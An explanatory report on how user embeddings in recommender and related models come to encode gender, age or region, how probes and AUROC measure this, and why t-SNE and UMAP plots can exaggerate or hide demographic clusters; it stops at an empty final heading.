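# Checking whether user embeddings cluster by gender, age or region, and what that means for privacy and fairness

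## What user embeddings are and what the question means

A user embedding is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a model learns or computes to represent one user. Recommender systems, social platforms and language models use these vectors largely because fifty numbers are much easier to compare than a history of several thousand clicks. Users who behave alike usually have vectors that are close together, so a recommender can offer one user what a similar user liked.

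User embeddings seldom have a dedicated dimension for gender, age or region, but they may still carry traces of all three because behaviour varies with them. Researchers check for these traces because someone who obtains the embeddings might infer facts that users never disclosed, and because a system that relies on the embeddings might treat groups of people differently. In this report, a demographic attribute is a fact about a user, such as gender, age group or region. Researchers take it from a label, usually something the user once entered in a form.

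### A small example

Matrix factorization, a long-established way of building recommenders, gives the simplest user embedding. The data form a large table with a row for each user, a column for each film and mostly empty cells. In the version that Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness*, start from, the model for a single cell is

rating = (user vector · film vector) + user's offset + error

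The dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The offset accounts for some people rating everything generously. For a user with the vector (0.9, −0.4) and an offset of 3.5, a film with the vector (1.0, 0.5) gives a product of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the model predicts 3.5 + 0.7 = 4.2 stars. A film with the vector (−0.8, 1.0) gives a product of −1.12, so the model predicts about 2.4 stars.

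Training adjusts the user and film vectors until the predictions come close to the ratings people gave. The individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because applying the same rotation to every user vector and every film vector leaves all the products unchanged. Looking for "the gender coordinate" is therefore mostly futile. If the vectors encode gender at all, it probably lies along a direction that mixes many coordinates.

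### Other kinds of user embedding

Factorization needs only a table, but most newer systems use sequence encoders, which are neural networks that take in a user's purchases, plays or payments in order and produce one vector. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes learned vectors of this general kind as the dominant choice in recommendation, efficient for retrieving items but hard to interpret.

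A user embedding can also come from a person's writing. *POLAR* (Bento, Buzelin and colleagues, 2026) gives each author a private token, places it before all of that author's posts, and trains a language model a little further until the token's vector summarises how the author writes. Annotators, who label data for machine learning, sometimes get vectors too, so that a model can predict how each of them would judge a given post. A chatbot's hidden state, the large set of numbers it computes internally as it processes a conversation, may hold information about the person typing and so can act as a temporary user embedding. Developers don't design this state as a user profile, and it changes with every message.

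All of these embeddings are opaque. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* that there is no straightforward way to audit what an embedding contains about a user. The obvious thing to try is plotting the embeddings.

### The usual check

The standard procedure is short:

1. Train the model on behaviour alone, leaving out gender, age and region.
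2. Project the vectors to two dimensions, so that each user becomes a dot on a page. The usual tool is t-SNE, a projection method that tries to keep each point's near neighbours near it; UMAP is a popular alternative.
3. Colour each dot by the attribute.
4. Look. If the colours gather into clusters, groups of dots closer to one another than to the rest, conclude that the model has picked up the attribute. If they mix, conclude that it has not.

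Researchers still use this check. In *Wavelet-Driven Masked Multiscale Reconstruction for PPG Foundation Models*, Thukral, Tanade and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 17 million ten-second pulse recordings from about 32,000 people wearing Samsung smartwatches. The model was trained only to fill in masked parts of the signal, so age played no part in training. They then coloured a t-SNE plot of the model's vectors by age bin, saw slight clustering, and took it as a sign that the vectors encode age.

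Clusters are evidence that behaviour reveals demographics only if step 1 leaves out demographic features. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) includes a UMAP plot in which white and nonwhite annotators occupy distinct regions and education varies roughly from left to right. But that model builds its vectors from the annotators' demographic features, so the plot shows that training preserved this information, not that race or education can be inferred from behaviour.

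### Four claims that a plot runs together

A reader who sees a plot with well-separated colours is likely to come away believing four things at once:

- **The attribute forms clusters.** Users who share it lie closer to one another than to everyone else.
- **The attribute is decodable.** A probe can predict it from the vectors better than it could without them. A probe is a simple classifier: the researcher trains it on the vectors of users whose gender, say, is on record, and tests it on users it has not seen.
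- **The model uses the attribute.** The encoded information changes what the model outputs.
- **People are harmed by it.**

None of these follows automatically from the one before.

Clusters in a plot of user embeddings don't by themselves show that an attribute such as gender can be decoded from the embeddings. The projection can show groups that don't exist in the original vectors, and even real clusters may be unrelated to the attribute used to colour the points. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) clusters annotators by their labelling behaviour. Chi-squared tests on the English-language portion, with 174 men and 174 women, found no significant association between an annotator's cluster and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. Knowing an annotator's cluster therefore tells a researcher little about any of these attributes.

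An attribute can also be decodable without forming clusters. This matters more in practice than the reverse case, because it leads people to declare vectors free of the attribute when they are not. Suppose each vector has 50 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that men and women, in equal numbers, differ on average by half a standard deviation in every coordinate. A probe can guess gender correctly about 60% of the time from any single coordinate, and about 96% of the time by combining all 50. Yet the typical distance between two men is about 10, and between a man and a woman about 10.6. A method that relies on neighbours therefore has very little signal to use, and a plot may well show one mixed cloud.

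Something like this spreading occurs in real models. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) trained classifiers to predict gender from the vectors of BERT, a language model, and removing the single most informative dimension barely lowered their accuracy. BERT's vectors do not represent users, but the geometry is the same.

Age raises a further difficulty because there is no reason to expect it to form separate clusters. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) arranged Canadian respondents to the World Values Survey on a map by the similarity of their answers. Age groups appeared in order across the map, and position correlated with age at 0.85. Someone looking for separate clusters could miss or dismiss such a gradient.

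A system may not use an attribute even when a probe can decode it from the user's vector, because the system's later stages may ignore that information. For example, a bank might compute a risk score as a weighted sum of the 32 numbers in a customer's vector. The score depends on only one direction in the vector space and is unaffected by changes in the 31 directions perpendicular to it. If gender is encoded entirely in those 31 directions, a probe may decode it perfectly even though it has no effect on the score. To show that a system uses an attribute, a researcher has to alter the encoded attribute and check whether the output changes.

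Showing that a model uses a personal characteristic does not establish harm either. A health model that uses a wearer's age to estimate blood pressure may serve the wearer better. Using a personal characteristic in a loan model, however, could be illegal. Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) note in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* that most countries strictly prohibit the use of characteristics such as gender or race in loan decisions. Whether anyone is worse off depends on the decision and on who is affected by its errors, and neither can be determined from the geometry of the embeddings. Bento and colleagues cite earlier work which found that bias scores computed in a model's vector space may be only loosely related to downstream harms.

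The four claims do not have to be established in order. Resheff and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the gender of some users, trains a probe on their vectors, and infers the gender of everyone else. This is attribute inference, the prediction of something a person has not disclosed, and it works whether or not the recommender uses gender. A privacy concern therefore requires only that an attribute can be decoded from the vectors, while a concern about unequal treatment usually requires evidence that the recommender uses it.

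### MovieLens 1M and how to read a score

Much of the evidence about recommenders comes from one old dataset, GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003). GroupLens is a research group at the University of Minnesota that runs a film recommendation site. The dataset contains 1,000,209 ratings by 6,040 people who joined the site in 2000 and each rated at least 20 films. It also lists every user's gender, age range, occupation and zip code. GroupLens left demographic information out of its later release of ten million ratings, which is probably one reason researchers still use the smaller dataset.

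Of the 6,040 users, 71.7% are men, and 34.7% are aged 25 to 34, the largest of the seven age brackets. Guessing "man" for every user would therefore be right 71.7% of the time. This is the majority baseline for gender, the accuracy of always guessing the most common group. Every result on the dataset needs to be compared with the baseline for the attribute being predicted. Resheff and colleagues trained probes on the vectors of an ordinary recommender and reached up to 77.8% accuracy for gender and 44.9% for age bracket. The age probe was less accurate, but it improved more on its baseline, by about 10 percentage points compared with about 6 for the gender probe.

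Accuracy can miss a difference between clumps when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose a plot of these users shows two clumps, one containing 58.5% of them and made up of 80% men, and the other containing the remaining 41.5% and made up of 60% men. The difference in colour would be easy to see. But "man" is still the best guess in both clumps, so a probe given only a user's clump scores 71.7%, exactly the baseline.

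For this reason many researchers report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen man a higher "man" score than a randomly chosen woman, counting ties as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1, whatever the share of men in the data. In the two-clump example the AUROC is about 0.62, which reflects the weak signal that accuracy did not show.

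Published values vary widely. Thukral and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.78 for the smartwatch model on a two-way age classification, which is much more informative than "slight clustering". *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports 0.996, near the top of the scale, for predicting self-reported gender from text embeddings of admissions applications.

Every such score also depends on demographic labels, which are rough. GroupLens states that MovieLens users supplied their demographic information voluntarily and that nobody checked it. The dataset includes only people who gave some information, and they may differ from those who gave none. Gender is recorded as M or F, so results on MovieLens 1M don't cover anyone outside those two categories. Binary gender is also the norm in other datasets, such as the Yahoo film dataset described in *A Closer Look on Gender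 Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025). Age is recorded in brackets, so users aged 25 and 34 share a label while a user aged 35 gets a different one. Labels are also often missing. In the data from the music site Last.fm that *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) examines, 9% of users have no recorded gender and 20% have no recorded age.

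Sometimes it is unclear what a label refers to. In *Temporal Contrastive Transformer for Financial Crime Detection*, Butvinik, Marcus and colleagues (2026) present a UMAP plot of payment histories with markers sized by "customer age". They observe smooth age-related structure, although age was not a training signal. They do not define the term, and the transactions belong to business entities, so it could mean a person's age or how long a firm has been a customer.

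## How demographic information enters vectors that were never given it

Leaving gender out of a recommender's inputs does not keep it out of the user embeddings. Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, using a podcast recommender at Spotify. They trained it once with users' gender among the inputs and once without. They then trained linear probes to predict gender from the user vectors of equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would be right half the time. The probes were right 99.3% of the time with gender as an input and about 82% of the time without it. The recommender kept its other inputs about users, so listening habits may not account for all of that 82%.

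Demographic information probably enters user embeddings because groups differ on average in what they choose. The model compresses each person's choices into a short vector, which has to keep whatever helps to predict choices, and that usually includes the average differences between groups.

### From choices to vectors

Kozaczuk and colleagues, a team at Amazon, analyse a model of user behaviour from which this can be derived. They assume a fixed set of behavioural modes, which are recognisable patterns such as "dog lover" or "binge-watcher". Each user mixes a few of these modes. The weight w_k is the share of the user's behaviour that comes from mode k, so a user's weights are never negative and add up to 1. If the embedding is an average of the vectors of the items a user chose, then in expectation

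u = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

where d_k is the average vector of the items people choose when they are acting in mode k.

Nothing in this formula refers to gender or age. But suppose we average it over everyone in group A, do the same for group B, and subtract. The mode vectors d_k are the same for everybody, so only the weights differ:

mean of A − mean of B = Σ (average w_k in A − average w_k in B) d_k

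The gap between the groups is therefore zero only if their average weights are the same or the differences cancel. They can cancel when several modes have similar vectors. For example, if women lean towards "coffee connoisseur" and men towards "home barista", and the two modes involve nearly the same products, most of the gap disappears. The derivation also assumes that men and women behave alike within a mode. If they don't, the mode can be split in two and the formula still holds.

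Suppose action films have the mode vector (1, 0) and romances have (0, 1). Group A puts an average weight of 0.6 on action and 0.4 on romance, and group B does the reverse. The group means are then (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which differ by (0.2, −0.2).

The two groups still overlap widely. If the action weight has a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group, about 31% of group A falls below 0.5 and about 31% of group B falls above it. A probe that splits users at the midpoint is correct about 69% of the time, and a plot shows one continuous spread of users. Real embeddings mix many modes, so a probe can do better by adding up many small differences, as in the earlier 50-coordinate example.

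### Looking for modes in trained embeddings

The formula is exact, in expectation, only for embeddings that average item vectors. For neural sequence encoders, it depends on the superposition hypothesis, a conjecture that networks represent concepts as directions and add those directions together. Kozaczuk and colleagues tested whether they could recover the modes from the vectors alone.

Their tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activation, which pushes most activations to zero. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. Its direction estimates some d_k, and its activation for a given user estimates that user's w_k. A language model then names the feature by comparing ten users who activate it strongly with ten who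 don't activate it at all. Other groups have applied sparse autoencoders to recommenders for different purposes. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) interprets item vectors from matrix factorization, and *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) makes recommendations steerable.

In real data nobody knows the true modes, so Kozaczuk and colleagues first defined 75 of their own, including "new parent", "men's grooming" and "makeup enthusiast", and gave each of 100,000 synthetic users between two and six. A language model wrote the purchase histories, with 5 to 20% of orders unrelated to the user's modes. A transformer recommender trained on these histories produced vectors of 256 numbers, from which the sparse autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 mode directions. Its estimates of individual users' weights were less accurate, with an average cosine similarity of 0.58 to the true weights (1 would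 be a perfect match). The best possible linear method, fitted using the true weights, reached 0.78.

The synthetic users have no gender or age. The experiment therefore supports the formula, but it doesn't measure demographic leakage.

The researchers then tested the method on two real datasets. One of them, Open e-commerce, contains 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 US consumers, who also answered a survey about life events. The embedding was a compressed table of purchase counts by category, for which the formula should hold fairly closely. The researchers described an audience in plain English, used a language model to pick the features whose names fitted the description, and ranked users by their activations on those features. The AUROC averaged about 0.72 for finding people who had become parents or moved home in 2021. If n users had reported the event, the top n in the ranking included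 about 5.3 times as many of them as a random selection of n users would.

The MovieLens 1M experiment used two transformer recommenders, one trained to predict the next film and the other to fill in masked films. For 32 requests such as "fans of Stanley Kubrick films", the AUROC was about 0.69 with both recommenders.

Because these requests concern taste and the "correct" users were defined by the titles they had watched, the language model might have succeeded just by matching titles. As a control, Kozaczuk and colleagues ran the same procedure on 14 of the MovieLens labels for age, gender and occupation, which no stage of the procedure had seen. The average AUROC was 0.58 for the next-film recommender and 0.60 for the masked-film one, against 0.54 for a baseline that compared the request with the text of the titles a user had watched. The top of the ranking contained about twice as many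 members of the requested group as expected by chance, compared with 1.28 times as many for the text baseline.

An AUROC of 0.6 is weak, and we can learn little about gender or age from an average over 14 labels. But the method wasn't trained on the labels. It inferred from feature names which tastes go with, for example, being retired. A probe trained on labelled users would probably do better, so these figures are likely a low estimate of what the vectors contain.

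Kozaczuk and colleagues also cite work on language models that casts some doubt on sparse autoencoders themselves, because dictionaries of frozen random directions did as well as trained ones. On their synthetic data, a variant of this random baseline did about as well as trained dictionaries only when the vectors were small, and they did not test it on the real data. The demographic result doesn't depend much on the choice of tool, however, since features built from k-means clusters also beat the text baseline.

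Some of the MovieLens features reflected only how much a person watches, not their taste. To find them, the team compared the users in whom each feature was strongest with other users who had watched equally many films. If no genre or era was more common among the first group, they relabelled the feature "heavy-watcher engagement axis". If men in a dataset rate more films than women, a demographic probe may likewise predict gender partly from the number of films rated, even where both groups like the same films.

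Kozaczuk and colleagues see a privacy risk in their own method. When embeddings are searchable in plain language, anyone who holds the vectors and the example users' histories can infer sensitive traits more easily. The researchers also suggest that named features make sensitive directions easier to detect and delete from the vectors, but they report no experiment that does this. However, under the group-mean formula, a gap made up of small differences in many modes would largely survive deleting one mode.

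### Age and income in survey and census data

*SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, the source of the age-ordered map described earlier, looks for the same effect without a recommender. The researchers used answers from five countries to 22 World Values Survey questions on ethics and morals, leaving out age. No single question correlated strongly with age. In Canada, the largest correlation was −0.35 and the average was −0.09. The researchers also used 27,024 US census records, leaving out age, income and capital gains. They then removed the columns most strongly correlated with age and income, which made the effect harder to find than it would be for a company that kept all its data.

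Their method is a self-organizing map, a square grid in which each cell holds a prototype, meaning a made-up set of answers. Training takes one respondent at a time, finds the closest prototype, and moves it and its neighbours on the grid slightly towards the respondent's answers. The grid is unusually large, with about 195,000 prototypes for the 4,018 Canadians under the researchers' scaling rule.

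Each respondent then has three coordinates: row, column, and the distance between their answers and the closest prototype. The reported correlations with age and income come from this third coordinate. The 0.85 correlation for Canada is therefore between age and how closely the map reproduces a person's answers, not between age and the person's position on the map. Ordering the cluster centres by the third coordinate put the age groups in the right sequence for Canada, Romania and Germany, but only partly for China and the United States.

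The table gives the absolute value of the Spearman rank correlation between the omitted attribute and the best single axis of each method. An autoencoder here is a network that compresses the answers and then reconstructs them, with no sparsity penalty.

| Data and omitted attribute | t-SNE | Autoencoder | Self-organizing map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, age | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Romania, age | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
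| Germany, age | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| China, age | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| United States, age | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Census, age | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Census, income | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Census, capital gains | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The largest autoencoder rebuilt the Canadian answers almost perfectly, so its vectors must hold nearly everything that the answers reveal about age, but that information isn't lined up with one axis. A later version of the paper scores the competing methods in a way that does not depend on how their axes are rotated. The best score among them rises to 0.44, for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. The researchers trained no probes because they wanted to know what shows up without labels, so the table cannot rank the methods by how much information they retain.

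The high figures in the last column also need some care. The February 2026 version reports a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the Romanian correlation of 0.59. That p-value fits about 75 data points, and with 3,200 respondents it would be far smaller. The researchers may have correlated averages over groups of respondents, which tends to produce much higher correlations than comparing individuals. *SOMnibus* reports the same 0.85 on the same two datasets, apparently with the same method, so it does not independently confirm the result.

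The more modest finding seems solid. Weak traces of age in 22 answers combine into a signal that several unsupervised methods detect, with correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in most of the countries.

### Earlier work on matrix factorization

Researchers had found demographic information in recommender data well before this. *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013) builds on the same group's earlier finding that film ratings predict gender with 80% accuracy. The paper adds a separate offset to matrix factorization for each film and type of user, so the model learns directly how differently men and women rate a given film. A recommender could then infer a new user's gender in few questions by choosing which films to ask about.

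Bobadilla, González-Prieto and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Feature Selection to Unhide Demographic Recommender Systems Factors*, tried to find out which coordinates carry the information. Their method, Deep UnHide, starts with user vectors of 100 numbers and trains a small neural network h to output 1 for men and 0 for women. It then freezes the network and searches for an input that the network would classify as a typical man. Starting from a vector p of zeros or random numbers, it repeatedly applies

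p ← p + η (t − h(p)) ∇h(p)

where t is the target (1 for a man), η is a small step size and ∇h(p) is the direction in which the network's output rises fastest. A second run with t = 0 gives a typical woman. After both vectors are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the coordinates on which they differ most count as the most relevant to gender.

On a MovieLens dataset of 943 users, the films that best matched the "female" vector included *Evita*, *Dirty Dancing* and *Little Women*, and those that best matched the "male" vector included *Die Hard*, *Aliens* and *Trainspotting*. The disaster film *Dante's Peak* was also classed as female. On an anime site with 69,600 users, the network classified gender with 82% accuracy, but Bobadilla and colleagues don't report the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender, so it is hard to say how much the vectors contributed. Accuracy rose when the classifier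 used more coordinates, which suggests that the gender information was spread across many of them. Because the coordinates of a factorization can be rotated freely, a "gender factor" found in one training run may not exist in the next.

### What makes the signal stronger or weaker

According to the formula, the gap between men's and women's average vectors should grow with the difference in what they choose, and it would be zero if both picked every kind of item equally often. The Spotify study gives some direct evidence of the role of items. Sports podcasts had vectors associated with male users and true-crime podcasts with female users, and removing gender from the inputs weakened these associations by only about a fifth. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* cites work that used Facebook likes, which people choose freely, to predict traits including age and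 gender with 85 to 95% accuracy.

The length of a user's history should matter too, though this is an inference from the formula. An embedding that averages a user's items is a noisy estimate of that user's tastes. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so going from 20 ratings to 500 would cut it by a factor of five. People in the same group would still have different tastes, so even very long histories might not make the groups separable.

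Demographic information can also enter through social ties. If a platform builds its vectors from a friendship graph, two people's vectors can be close even if they have never chosen the same item. Friends often live near each other and are similar in age, so one would expect the vectors to reflect region and age. Embeddings of friendship graphs do show clusters by city.

Larger vectors should leak more demographic information, because different modes don't have to share directions as much and so cancel less. In the synthetic experiment of Kozaczuk and colleagues, the best linear method's match with the true weights fell from 0.78 to 0.58 when they trained the recommender with 64 numbers per user instead of 256. That experiment measured modes, but Resheff and colleagues measured demographic leakage directly and found that it also grew with vector size.

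There is less evidence on the effect of training objectives. Predicting the next film and filling in masked films gave almost the same result on the demographic labels (0.58 and 0.60), but the two tasks are similar, and both train a model to use anything that helps predict viewing. Embeddings trained on an objective that depends less on taste, such as predicting only how often someone logs in, would presumably retain less about gender wherever men and women log in equally often.

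## How t-SNE draws clusters and when the picture misleads

A plot has two dimensions and a user embedding may have 256, so a plot cannot show most of what the vectors contain, and the projection determines which part it shows. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) presents t-SNE, which modifies an older method called stochastic neighbour embedding to make it easier to optimise and less likely to crowd points into the middle of the map.

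### How the algorithm works

t-SNE converts the distances between users' vectors into affinities, which are high for near neighbours and close to zero for almost everyone else. It then moves dots around the page until the affinities between the dots resemble the affinities between the vectors.

The affinity of user i for user j follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve:

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

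Here d_ij is the distance between the vectors for users i and j, σ_i is the width of the curve for user i, and the sum runs over all users except i, so each user's affinities add up to 1. If a user has only two neighbours, at distances 1 and 3, and the width is 1, the numerators are e^−0.5 = 0.607 and e^−4.5 = 0.011, which gives affinities of 0.982 and 0.018. The second neighbour is three times as far away as the first and has about 1/55 of its affinity.

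Researchers set the perplexity, and the algorithm finds the width for each user that produces it. Perplexity is 2^H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of that user's affinities. If a user has equal affinity for k others and none for the rest, the perplexity is exactly k, so it is roughly the number of neighbours that matter. In the example it is only 1.09, because nearly all the affinity goes to one neighbour. A perplexity of 1.5 would require a width of 1.48 and give affinities of 0.86 and 0.14. In real plots the perplexity is usually between 5 and 50.

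User j may be i's nearest neighbour without i being j's, so t-SNE averages the two directions:

p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

where n is the number of users. For the dots on the page, at positions y_i, it uses a different curve, the Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom:

q_ij = (1 + |y_i − y_j|²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + |y_k − y_l|²)⁻¹

This curve falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. t-SNE uses it because a plane has less room than a high-dimensional space. In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) generated ten equally distant clusters in ten dimensions and laid them out in the plane without stretching the distances between them. The clusters overlapped because they formed a ring with space for only about four of them. The slower curve makes room by stretching moderate distances. In the earlier example, if the nearer neighbour is at distance 1 on the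 page, t-SNE would have to put the farther one at distance 10.4 instead of 3 to reproduce the affinity ratio of 55. Wide white gaps between clusters therefore come partly from the formula.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the two sets of affinities disagree:

KL = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

t-SNE minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p, the affinities of pairs of users in the original space, and q, their affinities on the page. The divergence is zero when the two match perfectly, and it is asymmetric. If two users are close in the original space but far apart on the page, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, the pair adds 0.023 to the total. If the values are swapped, so that two users who are far apart in the original space are close on the page, the pair adds −0.002. (Single terms can be negative, though the total cannot.) Separating neighbours is therefore penalised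 directly, while placing distant users together is penalised only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and affinity given to those users leaves less for other pairs.

The dots start in random positions, or in positions taken from another method, and move by gradient descent. At each step, dot i moves a little way against the gradient

4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(y_i − y_j) / (1 + |y_i − y_j|²)

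t-SNE pulls two dots together when their similarity in the original embedding space (p) is greater than their similarity in the picture (q), and pushes them apart when it is smaller. The dots settle where these forces balance, which may not be the best possible layout.

For the first few hundred steps, most programs multiply every p_ij by a constant, often 12. During this stage, called early exaggeration, attraction dominates and neighbours contract into tight clumps. The program then restores the true values and the clumps spread out. Coda and colleagues cite a proof by Cai and Ma that early exaggeration approximates spectral clustering, a method that groups points by how well connected they are. They add that when the data have only weak clusters, running this stage too long creates false ones.

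### What UMAP and PCA preserve

Like t-SNE, UMAP works from near neighbours and balances attraction against repulsion. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) attributes the main difference to UMAP's stronger attraction, which makes clusters more compact and pronounced. A UMAP plot with tighter clumps than a t-SNE plot of the same users is therefore no evidence that the users are more clustered.

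PCA plots the vectors along the two perpendicular directions in which they vary most, without considering which vectors are neighbours. Distances on the page therefore leave out any differences in the other directions. PCA can show a group difference well when it is one of the largest sources of variation. In the earlier example of 50 coordinates, where men and women differ by half a standard deviation in each, the direction that separates them has a variance of about 4.1 and every other direction has a variance of 1, so PCA would put gender on the horizontal axis. In a real recommender, however, tastes that have little to do with gender probably account for most of the variance. A gender difference could then be in the fifth or twentieth component, which a two-dimensional plot omits.

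De Bodt and colleagues compared the methods on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model encoded as vectors of 768 numbers. The first two principal components covered less than 7% of the variance, and the PCA plot was blurry. t-SNE and UMAP produced clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics. Across the study's four datasets, t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours. Distances on the page correlated most strongly with true distances for PCA and multidimensional scaling, a method designed to preserve distances.

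### Why weak clusters can look strong

If we add 100 to both squared distances in the earlier example of a user with neighbours at distances 1 and 3, the distances become √101 ≈ 10.05 and √109 ≈ 10.44. The two neighbours are now almost equally far away, but their affinities are still 0.982 and 0.018, because each numerator and the sum of the numerators shrink by the same factor, e^−50, which cancels.

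Adding the same constant to every squared distance between users doesn't change a t-SNE plot, whatever the constant or the number of users. Multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change it either, because the widths t-SNE uses grow or shrink to match. The plot therefore depends only on the relative sizes of the differences between squared distances, and any distance that all pairs of users share disappears from it. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) worked out what this means for clusters in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*.

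To do that they needed a measure of how clustered a dataset is, and the main one they used is the silhouette score. For user i, let a(i) be the average distance to the other members of the user's own group and b(i) the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

and the score of the dataset is the average over all users. It is near 1 when groups are tight and far apart, near 0 when there is no separation, and negative when users are typically closer to another group than to their own. The groups can come from a clustering algorithm, in which case the score describes the clusters that the algorithm found, or from a label such as gender.

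If every user is at distance 2 from members of their own group and 5 from members of the other, the silhouette score is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.2 and 11.2 and lowers the score to 0.09, but the t-SNE plot would be the same.

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with a grouping, and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is ε times the original and whose possible t-SNE plots are exactly the same at every perplexity. A possible plot is any layout in which t-SNE's forces balance. To construct the impostor, they shrink all squared distances by the same factor, add 1 to each, and compute a set of points with those distances. A plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can therefore come from data with any score from almost 0 to 1.

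One test of the recipe used a standard genomics dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE plots of the real cells and the impostor are practically indistinguishable and show the same well-separated islands, although the distances between points in the impostor barely vary. PCA plots of the two datasets differ visibly. The paper's opening example is more extreme. In it, t-SNE arranges 100 points from a 100-dimensional space into two tidy clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.918 in the plot and 0.006 in the original space.

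The impostor theorem adds a constant to every squared distance between users. This doesn't change the order of the distances, so each user in the impostor keeps the same nearest neighbours. If men and women formed two groups in the original vectors, the impostor would still contain information about gender, and a probe could probably find it. A t-SNE plot can therefore greatly overstate the separation between two groups that really do differ.

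An exact impostor also needs up to n − 1 dimensions. For the 6,040 users of MovieLens 1M that is 6,039, far more than a recommender's vectors have. But noise has a similar effect in fewer dimensions, since independent noise in many coordinates adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. In the 50-coordinate example, individual differences add about 100 to the squared distance between any two users, and a difference in gender adds another 12.5, so the silhouette score for gender is only about 0.06. t-SNE removes the shared 100. Whether it then separates men from women depends on how much the noise varies from pair to pair. Across the squared distances from a single user, the noise has a standard deviation of about 17, more than the 12.5 from gender, so the plot may or may not show two groups.

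Removing shared distance can also be useful. Bergam and colleagues plotted samples from two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the distances between points became nearly uniform, but the t-SNE plots still correctly showed two clusters. This may help a researcher who only wants to know whether groups differ systematically, but it misleads readers who take the width of the gap between clusters as a measure of how much the groups differ.

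### Small changes that redraw the plot

Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE can be unstable. Any two plots that t-SNE can produce for n points at a given perplexity, however different they look, can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. These datasets are close to a regular simplex, an arrangement in which all points are equally far from one another. Starting with 200 equidistant points, the researchers changed the squared distances by at most 1% and got many very different plots.

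User embeddings are seldom that close to equidistant, so the theorem doesn't imply that every t-SNE plot is arbitrary. With 50 independent coordinates, squared distances vary by about 20% around their mean, and with 256, by about 9%. The risk of an arbitrary plot is greatest for long vectors with weak structure, because their distances are closest to equal.

A t-SNE plot can also fail to show clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two well-separated Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the others, the clusters disappeared from the plot.

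The extra point sits at the mean of the data and acts as a hub. In 2,000 dimensions, its squared distance to any other point is about half the squared distance between two ordinary points, so it is every other point's nearest neighbour. Much of each point's affinity goes to the hub, leaving little to distinguish that point's own cluster from the other. The extra point does not affect PCA, because a point at the mean does not change the directions of greatest variance. In further tests, a single point was enough to disrupt t-SNE plots of up to 5,000 points. UMAP reacted less to one point, though several could still reshape its clusters.

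Producing the effect in text embeddings took more points. Bergam and colleagues used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each encoded as a vector of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 points chosen to connect the clusters could halve the t-SNE plot's silhouette score with respect to topic.

Something similar could happen by accident in a plot of user embeddings, though deliberate sabotage is unlikely. For example, a recommender might give every new user the average vector until they rate something, which would place them exactly where the hub is. Removing users with no history before plotting is an easy precaution.

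t-SNE can also hide outliers. Even the most isolated user has affinities that add up to 1, and these pull the user's dot toward the others. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can place a single outlier no further from the rest than roughly three to four times the diameter of the rest, whatever the true distance. In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 diameters, and outliers often ended up inside the main cloud. In a sample of 5,050 card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart while t-SNE mixed them in with ordinary purchases. A few users with very unusual tastes could likewise end up among ordinary users, with no sign in the plot that they are different.

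### The case for these plots

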